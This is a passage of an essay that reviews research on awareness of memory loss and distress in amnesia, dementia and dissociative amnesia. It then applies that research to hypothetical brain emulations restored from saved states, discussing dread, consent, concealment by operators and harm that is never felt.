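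In the first experiment, the patients' sadness also lasted longer than the healthy people's. Feinstein suggests this is because the patients did not know what had caused it and so could not deal with it. One patient told an interviewer that she can simply accept a good feeling, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why". If Feinstein is right, not knowing prolonged the distress, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim.

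There is no direct evidence for Feinstein's explanation. Merel Kindt, a psychologist who studies emotional memory, told National Geographic that the researchers could easily have tested it by telling the participants why they were sad. If the patients who were told had recovered sooner, that would have supported the explanation. Hippocampal damage might instead make emotions stronger in general. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with this damage also reacted more strongly than usual, as measured by the sweat on their skin, while making moral decisions, a task that did not involve a forgotten film.

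Neither experiment shows that people can be distressed about memory loss without knowing of it. The participants were sad about a film, and later they were sad about nothing in particular. The experiment would have worked the same way if they had been told their memory was poor or had known it all along. A lingering mood is different from distress about amnesia, and a questionnaire that measures only how sad someone feels cannot distinguish between them.

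However, distress that began with a moment of awareness could later look very much like distress without any awareness. By supper, the retired teacher with mnemonic anosognosia has forgotten the receptionist's embarrassing call, but she may still feel low. Her daughter would then see a mother who is unhappy because of her memory loss but unaware of it, even though the distress began when the teacher was briefly aware of the failure on the phone.

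### Emotional reactions to failure

Whether this happens depends on how patients react to their own failures. In 2012, Mograbi and colleagues gave people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls reaction-time and memory tasks. Each task had one version in which participants did well and one in which they failed. The researchers compared participants' estimates of their performance with their actual scores, asked them how they felt, and had raters judge their filmed facial expressions.

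The patients were worse than the controls at estimating their performance, but failure affected their feelings and facial expressions about as much as it affected the controls'. *Eliciting Implicit Awareness in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* takes this as one sign that the brain may process a deficit along two routes, only one of which leads to conscious knowledge. A commentary on the work, *The interaction between implicit and explicit awareness in anosognosia* (2012), stresses its importance for rehabilitation, because patients may react to failures they deny.

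The experiment does not show that people can be upset by memory failures they never consciously notice. If the two-route idea is right, this could happen, and it would be a counterexample to the claim that distress requires knowledge. But a patient in the experiment who scores 3 out of 10 and thinks he scored 6 has poor awareness by this measure, yet still thinks he got four answers wrong, which may be enough to annoy him. To show that the reaction was unconscious, researchers would have to find it in patients who believed they had made no mistakes.

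The other evidence for unconscious knowledge has a similar weakness. Martyr and colleagues (2011) used an emotional Stroop test, in which people name the colour of printed words and tend to slow down when a word's meaning distracts them. People with dementia were slower for words about dementia and forgetfulness than for neutral words, regardless of how aware of their condition they seemed when asked. Their caregivers, who did not have dementia, also slowed down. The words may distract anyone whose life is dominated by the illness, so the test does not show that patients who seemed unaware were thinking about their own memory.

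There is better evidence that people with amnesia can learn to avoid something without remembering why. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts a well-known case in which the psychologist Édouard Claparède pricked an amnesic woman with a pin hidden between his fingers as he shook her hand. She was later reluctant to take his hand, although she had no specific memory of the pinprick. According to *Like a rolling stone*, people with profound amnesia can learn the emotional value of experiences and make decisions based on it. Similarly, a person who has repeatedly been embarrassed at a weekly card game might start to dread it without recalling any of the games he lost. He would be suffering from the effects of his memory loss, but he would dread the game.

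Researchers could look for this kind of lasting distress by giving people with mnemonic anosognosia a memory test they are bound to fail, waiting until they have forgotten it, and then asking how they feel and whether their memory is good. A control group would succeed at an equally long and tiring task. If the people who failed were still unhappier than the control group half an hour later, and still insisted that their memory was fine, their distress would have come from a memory failure they no longer knew about.

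### Knowing and not minding

*Anosodiaphoria*, the acknowledgement of a deficit without concern about it, seems by definition to be a case of knowing about a severe memory loss without being distressed by it. In terms of Agnew and Morris's model, people with anosodiaphoria still detect their memory failures and may even update their view of themselves, but the failures no longer have the emotional effect they would have on most people.

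A counterexample to the claim that knowing about one's memory loss is enough to cause distress must be a patient who understands how bad their memory is and is still not distressed. Korsakoff's unworried patient is not one, because he thought his memory had always been poor. Volpe and Hirst's two aneurysm patients are better examples, but only ten days had passed since their operations. A patient still in hospital may agree that he forgets things without having thought about how that will affect his work, and may begin to worry when he gets home and tries to pay a bill.

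The patient's other emotions must also be normal. If a man is untroubled by his memory loss, his daughter's divorce and a kitchen fire alike, his calm shows only that his emotions are dulled. Apathy often accompanies unawareness in Alzheimer's disease, so it is a serious problem for the argument, and H.M.'s calm is hard to interpret for the same reason. The film experiments suggest a way to check. If an unconcerned patient cried at a sad film and laughed at a funny one, a general loss of feeling would be a much less plausible explanation for his calm. Feinstein's patients reacted this way, so severe amnesia alone does not abolish emotion.

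Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how common anosodiaphoria is among people with memory loss, partly because researchers have to decide how much concern would be appropriate. Using their method, for example, Bandiera and colleagues classed more than half of their most anxious group as unconcerned.

Some people with transient global amnesia also seem calm. In Döhring's study, 11% of patients behaved normally during the attack. They may have known about their amnesia and not minded, not known that anything was wrong, or hidden their fear. Döhring and colleagues did not record what each patient knew, so these cases don't support either half of the claim.

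The most convincing examples of knowledge without distress are the 61 highly aware people in the IDEAL study who scored below the cut-off for depression. Brain damage seems unlikely to have removed the concern of all 61. Some probably had good company, an easygoing temperament or a belief that they had already lived a full life.

### Dissociative amnesia

People with *dissociative amnesia*, also called functional amnesia, lose memories of their own past, sometimes including their name. Doctors cannot find brain damage that would explain the loss. These patients provide an unusual test because most of them can still form new memories. Psychiatrists often regard dissociation as a defence against an overwhelming experience, although Becquet and colleagues describe patients with no clear psychological cause.

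People with functional amnesia mostly retain new information, so they can remember that their past is missing. If one of them is calm, it cannot be because he keeps forgetting that he has amnesia. Clinicians have reported that some are strangely indifferent. Tramoni, Khalfa and colleagues (2008) write in *Undifferentiation of Somatic Responses to Emotions in a Case of Functional Amnesia* that reports of the condition have often mentioned emotional flattening, a general weakening of the person's feelings.

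If that is the reason for the indifference, these patients tell us little about whether knowledge causes distress in people whose emotions work normally. The patient whom Tramoni and colleagues studied does not fit the idea of indifference very well, because complaining of severe emotional flattening shows concern about at least one change. Their study compared this one patient's responses to peaceful and frightening videos with those of 13 controls, so it cannot show how often flattening occurs.

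All five of Becquet's patients complained about their memory loss, so they were not indifferent to it. A 26-year-old physiotherapist said she could not tell anecdotes about her life, which was harming her social life. She believed her memory had always been like this, but had only recently realised that other people's memories were different. A 24-year-old hairdresser went to a neurology department because she had lost certain memories, including her sister's wedding. She also had minor symptoms of depression. A factory worker in his forties woke up one morning unable to remember anything about himself.

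The physiotherapist's case fits the claim fairly well. She said her memory had been poor for as long as she could remember, and she seems to have sought help only after learning that this was unusual. But people who are content with a gap in their past have no reason to see a neurologist, so clinics will mostly see the ones who mind. Case reports may have the opposite bias, because doctors may be more likely to publish a report about a man who has forgotten his own name and doesn't care. So neither clinic samples nor case reports can show how common indifference is, and there seems to be no good figure. To get one, researchers would need to assess every new patient in a region and ask how they feel about the memory loss separately from their general mood.

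Even if many patients were calm, their calm would be hard to interpret. If people sometimes lose memories as a defence against something terrible, forgetting might relieve more distress than it causes. A woman who no longer remembers an assault may be upset to have lost two years of her life and still feel better than she did before, so her calm would not show that the memory loss itself was harmless to her.

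### Where each finding belongs

The table sorts these findings, along with some from earlier, by whether people knew that their memory was impaired and whether they were distressed.

| | Distressed | Not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Knew that their memory was impaired** | Anne after her diagnosis; Becquet's five patients with dissociative amnesia, who complained of their memory loss | The 61 highly aware people in IDEAL without depressed mood; people with anosodiaphoria, if they grasp how severe the loss is; reportedly, some people with dissociative amnesia |
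| **Did not know, or did not say so** | Acute patients with transient global amnesia, who knew that they were ill; people still sad about a film they had forgotten; people with Alzheimer's disease who reacted to failures they underestimated | Many people with Korsakoff's syndrome; many unaware people with Alzheimer's disease |

The claim predicts that the top right and bottom left cells will be empty. The IDEAL participants alone show that the top right cell is not, which refutes the strict claim that everyone who knows will be distressed, at least if distress means depression. The weaker claim, that knowing makes distress more likely, still holds, because aware people with dementia are more often depressed than unaware ones. The size of this difference depends heavily on what the person thinks will happen next. Schakelaar's patient could tell himself that his memory would soon return, whereas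 Anne had expected to work for almost another 20 years.

None of the findings in the bottom left cell is a clear counterexample. The people who had watched the films were not upset about their memory, and the people with Alzheimer's disease may have noticed some of their failures. The patients with transient global amnesia were distressed, probably because of their amnesia, and had not identified it as the cause. The evidence so far suggests that people can suffer from memory failure without knowing that their memory has failed, but they may have to notice, at least briefly, that something is wrong.

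## Would an emulation's distress over rollback depend on knowing about it?

An emulation is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. To make one, scientists would scan the brain's structure in detail and build a software model from the scan, as the philosopher Anders Sandberg explains in Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014). *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* adds that the model should match both the parts of the brain and how they affect one another.

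An emulation's *state* is the current values of all its variables, such as the activity of each neuron and the strength of each connection. A *saved state* is a file containing these values. In a *rollback*, the operators stop the emulation and restart it from an older saved state.

No human emulation exists yet, so any claim about how one would react to a rollback is reasoning from analogy, mostly with people who have amnesia. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* reports that scientists can record activity from nearly a whole brain only in animals as small as a roundworm or a fruit fly. The analogy also assumes that an emulation could be distressed. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software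 can suffer.

### Saved on Monday, restored on Thursday

Suppose Mira is an emulation of a translator's brain and can feel whatever the translator could feel. Her operators save her state on Monday morning. On Tuesday she phones her sister and they end a long quarrel, and by Wednesday she has finished a difficult chapter. On Thursday morning the operators restore the saved state. She remembers Monday's breakfast but not the phone call or the chapter.

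The table compares four versions of this story.

| What Mira learns | Who could be distressed | When | By what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and her surroundings match Monday | Her sister, but not Mira | After the rollback | The sister finds that Mira has forgotten their call |
| Nothing, but the clock says Thursday | Mira | Once she sees the clock | Three days have passed that she can't account for |
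| The operators tell her afterwards | Mira | Once they tell her | Their account of the rollback and of what she lost |
| On Wednesday she learns that the rollback is coming | Mira | From Wednesday until the rollback | The warning |

To match Monday, the operators would have to reset the clock, the news and Mira's inbox, and hide the finished chapter. Her sister would have to stay away or pretend that they were still not speaking. Each day between the save and the rollback adds more to hide, so this version is realistic only for short rollbacks or for an emulation that has little contact with others.

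Mira's last memory is of Monday. If she sees that it is Thursday, the clock may be wrong, her memory may be failing, or the operators may have switched her off on Monday and on again on Thursday. She can't tell a pause from a rollback from her memory alone, because it stops on Monday in both cases. An email she sent on Wednesday would show that it was a rollback. Until she finds one, she may be about as uneasy as a patient with transient global amnesia, who senses that something is wrong but can't identify it. Unlike that patient, she will remember the explanation once she hears it.

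*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* describes someone who learns of her memory loss afterwards. Shriya, a conscious AI with humanlike emotions, dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a company or friend installs her March backup in a new body. To the restored Shriya, it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Her friend Alaleh tells her about the main events she missed, and she has to retake a knitting course. She also inherits awkward obligations, such as lectures in China that she dreads and doesn't remember promising in July to give. Mira might similarly be less upset by the missing days than by having to translate the chapter again.

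### Why distress after a complete rollback needs a belief

People with amnesia may be distressed because brain damage has affected their mood, because they are still sad about something they have forgotten, or because their memory keeps failing. A complete rollback removes all of these causes. Mira's memory works normally on Thursday, so she will remember Thursday's events on Friday. Her mood from before the rollback is gone too, because the operators have restored the parts of the model that produce her moods.

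The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let *x* be the emulation's state and *u* be everything that reaches it from outside, such as sights, sounds and messages. The software works out each new state from the last one and from what has just come in:

x(next) = f(x(now), u(now))

The operators could also save a second copy of Mira on Monday, switch it off, and start it again on Thursday. This copy never lived through Tuesday or Wednesday, so it has no lost days to grieve for. Both copies start on Thursday with exactly the same *x*, and as long as they receive the same *u*, they will think, say and feel the same things. (If the model includes random noise, they will have the same chances of reacting in each way.) The erased days can therefore affect Mira only through something that reaches her from outside, so if she alone becomes distressed, she must have received some input that the other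 copy did not.

For Mira to be distressed *about the rollback*, that information must also lead her to believe, or at least suspect, that it happened. This is true by definition, as it is for distress about memory loss. The comparison adds that no hidden trace of the lost days can make her miserable without her knowing why.

Mira's distress depends on believing that there was a rollback rather than on knowing it, since a false belief would have the same effect. Suppose the operators tell both copies, "You lived through three days, and we have erased them." The two copies are in the same state and hear the same words, so they react in the same way, although only Mira has lost anything.

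An emulation's feelings might depend on more than its state and inputs, but anyone who believes this has little reason to expect the emulation to share the original person's feelings.

Like Mira, people who have had an alcohol blackout have to rely on what others tell them about the missing hours. The Psychologist describes a survey in which Nash and Takarangi asked students whether they had ever given false information to someone who had had a blackout. Seventy-six per cent said they might have done so by accident, 13.7% had deliberately made up details, and 7.1% had invented an entire event. The researchers suggest that people want to fill the gap so much that they may overrate whatever sources they have. Mira might trust her operators for the same reason, and an invented story about Tuesday could upset her as much as a true one.

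In principle, emulations would allow a much better test of whether knowing about memory loss causes distress than any study of patients. Researchers could restore the same state many times, then tell some copies that they had been rolled back, others that they had only been paused, and others nothing at all. Every copy would begin with the same personality, mood and memories, so none of these could explain a difference in distress. But the copies who became distressed would really suffer, even if they were erased afterwards.

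### Leftover moods and dread

The argument only works if the rollback is complete. Suppose the operators run Mira's brain and her simulated hormones as separate programs, and restore only the brain. If she was tense on Thursday morning, her stress hormones may still be high when she restarts. She would then be much like the amnesic patients who stayed sad after forgetting a sad film. The erased days would have caused her distress even though she had no beliefs about them, but she would not be distressed about the rollback unless she worked out the cause.

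Emotions may be one of the harder parts of a brain to copy correctly. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) suggested that early emulations might fail on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions. He was writing about flawed copies, not rollbacks, but operators who don't fully understand how a model produces moods may not know which files to restore.

Deleting only certain memories would be even riskier. If Mira had a terrible shock on Tuesday, it may have altered connections all over the model, including some that affect how easily she gets frightened. Operators who removed only her memory of the event could leave her jumpy without knowing why. Restoring the whole Monday state avoids this, but it also erases everything else she gained that week.

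Dread is a different kind of limit, because it comes before the rollback and does not depend on any trace surviving it. If Mira learns on Wednesday afternoon that the operators will restore her the next morning, she may be frightened all night. Anyone who interviews her at Thursday lunchtime will find her as calm as she was on Monday, with no evidence of the fear left in her, but she was still frightened for all those hours. Sandberg told Live Science that a suffering emulation "is as bad as a human suffering", and forgetting the suffering later does not seem to change that. Most people would not think a painful operation harmless just because the patient had forgotten the pain by the evening.

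The warning will also frighten Mira as long as she believes it. If the operators change their minds on Thursday and cancel the rollback, she will have been just as frightened, and she will remember the fear because her memory was not rolled back.

What she dreads depends on what she thinks a rollback is. If she expects to wake up as herself with three days missing, she may feel like a patient about to take a sedative that causes amnesia. If she thinks the restored Mira will be somebody else, she expects to die on Thursday morning. One emulation could therefore be annoyed by a rollback and another terrified, even if both had the same information about it.

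### Living under a policy of rollbacks

An emulation that knows its operators sometimes use rollbacks may worry about them even without any sign that one has happened. *Book Review* (2016), a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, describes how an employer could avoid paying for a surgeon's rest. The employer gives an emulated surgeon one full night of sleep and then saves a copy. When the surgeon gets tired, it finishes its operation and the employer replaces it with the well-rested copy, which starts the next one. The employer can repeat this forever, and every copy remembers only that one night's sleep.

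Suppose the employer has used the saved copy 1,000 times. Each time, the surgeon had the same memory of having just woken up, but that memory was up to date only the first time. If the surgeon knows about the policy and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 occasions, it should put the chance that this is the first at 1 in 1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason about one's place in time. Even so, a surgeon who knows the policy has good reason not to assume that it went to bed last night.

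Knowing that rollbacks happen could trouble even an emulation that has never had one. If Mira knows that her operators sometimes restore emulations secretly, she can't rule out that they have restored her. An ordinary slip, such as misplacing a file, might seem like evidence of a missing week. In 1982, Gísli Guðjónsson and James MacKeith described human patients who distrusted their memory so much that they relied on other people to tell them what had happened. We can only speculate about whether a rollback policy would have a similar effect on a healthy mind, and some emulations might get used to it as people get used to other risks.

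Hanson suggested that emulations might become somewhat paranoid about security, since anyone who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He also pointed out that someone could torture an emulation without leaving direct physical evidence. A rollback would also erase the victim's memory of the torture. An emulation that thought about this could fear that it had been tortured even if it never had, because its lack of such memories would not rule this out.

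### Consent, control and what was lost

An emulation may need to believe in a rollback to be distressed about it, but some emulations would probably believe in one and not mind. According to *Book Review*, Hanson expects emulations to be unusually relaxed about the deletion of copies. An emulation with a thousand other copies might think of going to sleep and not waking up as handing its work to another version of itself.

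According to the review, some emulations will think this way, and they are the ones who will volunteer for short jobs that end in deletion. If employers then copy the volunteers in large numbers, a survey of working emulations would find most of them calm. Because of this selection effect, the survey would reveal little about how an ordinary person would feel after a rollback.

Some people already say they wouldn't mind being copied. Holden writes in *What counts as death* that if someone vaporised him and made a copy of him elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting and be fine with it. It is easier to be relaxed about this while the machine is imaginary. Also, a copy made at the moment of destruction would remember everything, whereas Mira loses three days. A person could be happy to be copied and still hate to lose the memory of making up with a sister.

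Consent would presumably matter a great deal. Shriya might be glad of her backup, because without it the accident would have killed her permanently. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* also imagines that she becomes unrelentingly depressed and ends her life, hoping that a copy restored from before the depression will be happier. That copy would learn of her death and might well be upset by it, but Shriya had wanted the rollback.

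Whether a restored emulation remembers consenting to a rollback depends on when she consented. If Mira agrees on Monday, before the operators save her, the restored Mira will remember agreeing, but if she agrees on Wednesday, after the save, she won't. The operators can then show her a signed form or a recording, but she has to take their word that nobody pressured her and that she understood what she was signing. She may be nearly as angry as if she had never agreed.

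Amnesia usually comes from an illness or an accident, so there is often nobody to blame, but a rollback is something that other people do. Mira may be less upset about the missing days than about her operators' power to erase her week whenever they like, and knowing that they could do it again might frighten her more than the rollback they have already carried out. How well people with dementia coped seemed to depend on what they thought would happen next, and the same may be true of her.

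How much she minds will also depend on what she lost. Three days of routine work may be a nuisance, but the call with her sister could be very hard to lose, especially because her sister still remembers it. The length of the gap matters too. A rollback of ten years could take away a marriage, a career and most of what she had learned as an adult. If the gap is long enough, the person who wakes up may be too different from the one who lived those years to think of them as hers, and she may grieve for them less than her husband does.

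### Harm that nobody feels

If the operators restore Mira secretly and keep her surroundings the same, she won't be distressed about it, but they may still have harmed her. Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) is the best-known defence of the idea that something can be bad for a person who never finds out about it. One of his examples is a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. Nagel argues that finding out would make the man unhappy because the betrayal is already bad for him, so his unhappiness can't be what makes it bad.

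Another of Nagel's examples is closer to amnesia. An intelligent man has a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and someone looks after all his needs. Most people would think something terrible had happened to him, even though he is happy. Nagel explains this by comparing the man's life with the one he could have had. Death is similarly bad because it takes away the good things a person would otherwise have enjoyed.

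In *Our Stories*, Fischer (2009) defends this account on the condition that death is bad for a person only to the extent that it deprives them of a life that would have been good on balance, or at least minimally worth living. The same condition can apply to a rollback. If Mira's lost days improved her relationship with her sister, losing their effects is bad for her, but she may be better off without those days if they contained only an experience that would have haunted her for years.

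The oldest reply is Epicurus's argument that death cannot be bad for us because we no longer exist when it comes. This applies to a rollback only if Mira doesn't survive it. If the restored Mira is the same person, there is still somebody who can be worse off. If she is a different person, the Mira who lived until Thursday has died, and Epicurus and Nagel would disagree about whether that is bad for her. On Nagel's view, she has lost the rest of her life, which is much more than three days.

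Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which someone destroys an emulation and it comes back without the memories it formed after its last backup. These seem to him less bad than ordinary death, which permanently ends a person's experience and identity.

A follower of Epicurus might also say that the betrayed man is badly off only because he could find out. This is normally hard to test, since friends can always let something slip. A complete rollback in matching surroundings comes much closer to making discovery impossible. Anyone who still thinks the operators have harmed Mira must accept that a harm doesn't have to be felt, or even likely to be felt.

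Distress is also an unreliable measure of the harm. Mira and the copy that the operators paused from Monday to Thursday wake up with the same memories, and both have missed the same three days of news. But Mira enjoyed the call with her sister while it lasted, whereas the paused copy experienced nothing. If her three days were good, Mira had the better week. Yet she would probably be more upset to learn about the rollback than the copy would be to learn about the pause, because she had experiences to lose. If the three days were painful, she had the worse week, and her operators cannot put that right by hiding the rollback from her.

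### Should operators conceal a rollback?

The best argument for concealing a complete rollback from Mira is that it would prevent her distress, if that distress depends on believing the rollback happened. A person with severe amnesia might forget the news, but operators can't rely on Mira forgetting it, so telling her could upset her for a long time. The argument is strongest when the rollback is short, she lost nothing she would have wanted to keep, and there is no practical reason for her to know.

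There is often a practical reason to tell Mira, however. She may have promised on Tuesday to visit her sister, or made a mistake in a contract on Wednesday that she needs to fix. She can't deal with either if she doesn't know about it. Her sister would also have to lie to her or lose touch, and may not agree to. And if a stray email reveals the rollback a month later, Mira will have to cope with a month of deception as well as the original loss. The experience of people diagnosed with dementia is some reason to think that most emulations could cope with the truth, although dementia is rarely something one person has done to another.

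Concealment would also make it much easier for operators to mistreat emulations. They could force Mira to work without rest, or hurt her, and then restore her to a morning when she trusted them. She could not complain afterwards, and her calm would look like evidence that nothing was wrong. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* holds that someone who secretly deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs it or notices it is gone. Secretly erasing three days of her life seems no more acceptable.

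Concealing rollbacks also helps less as the practice becomes better known. An operator who conceals one rollback may spare one emulation some distress. But if it becomes common knowledge that operators do this, every emulation has reason to suspect that it has lost memories, even if it has never been rolled back. A rule requiring operators to disclose every rollback would give some emulations bad news, but the others could trust that they had not been rolled back.

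Operators could instead ask Mira, before they save her, whether she would want to know about a rollback. She would remember her answer afterward, and they could keep a record of each rollback that she or someone she trusts could check. If she chose not to know, she would accept some uncertainty about her past to be spared particular pieces of bad news. Some people would choose this and others would hate it, so a single rule for all emulations would probably suit many of them badly.
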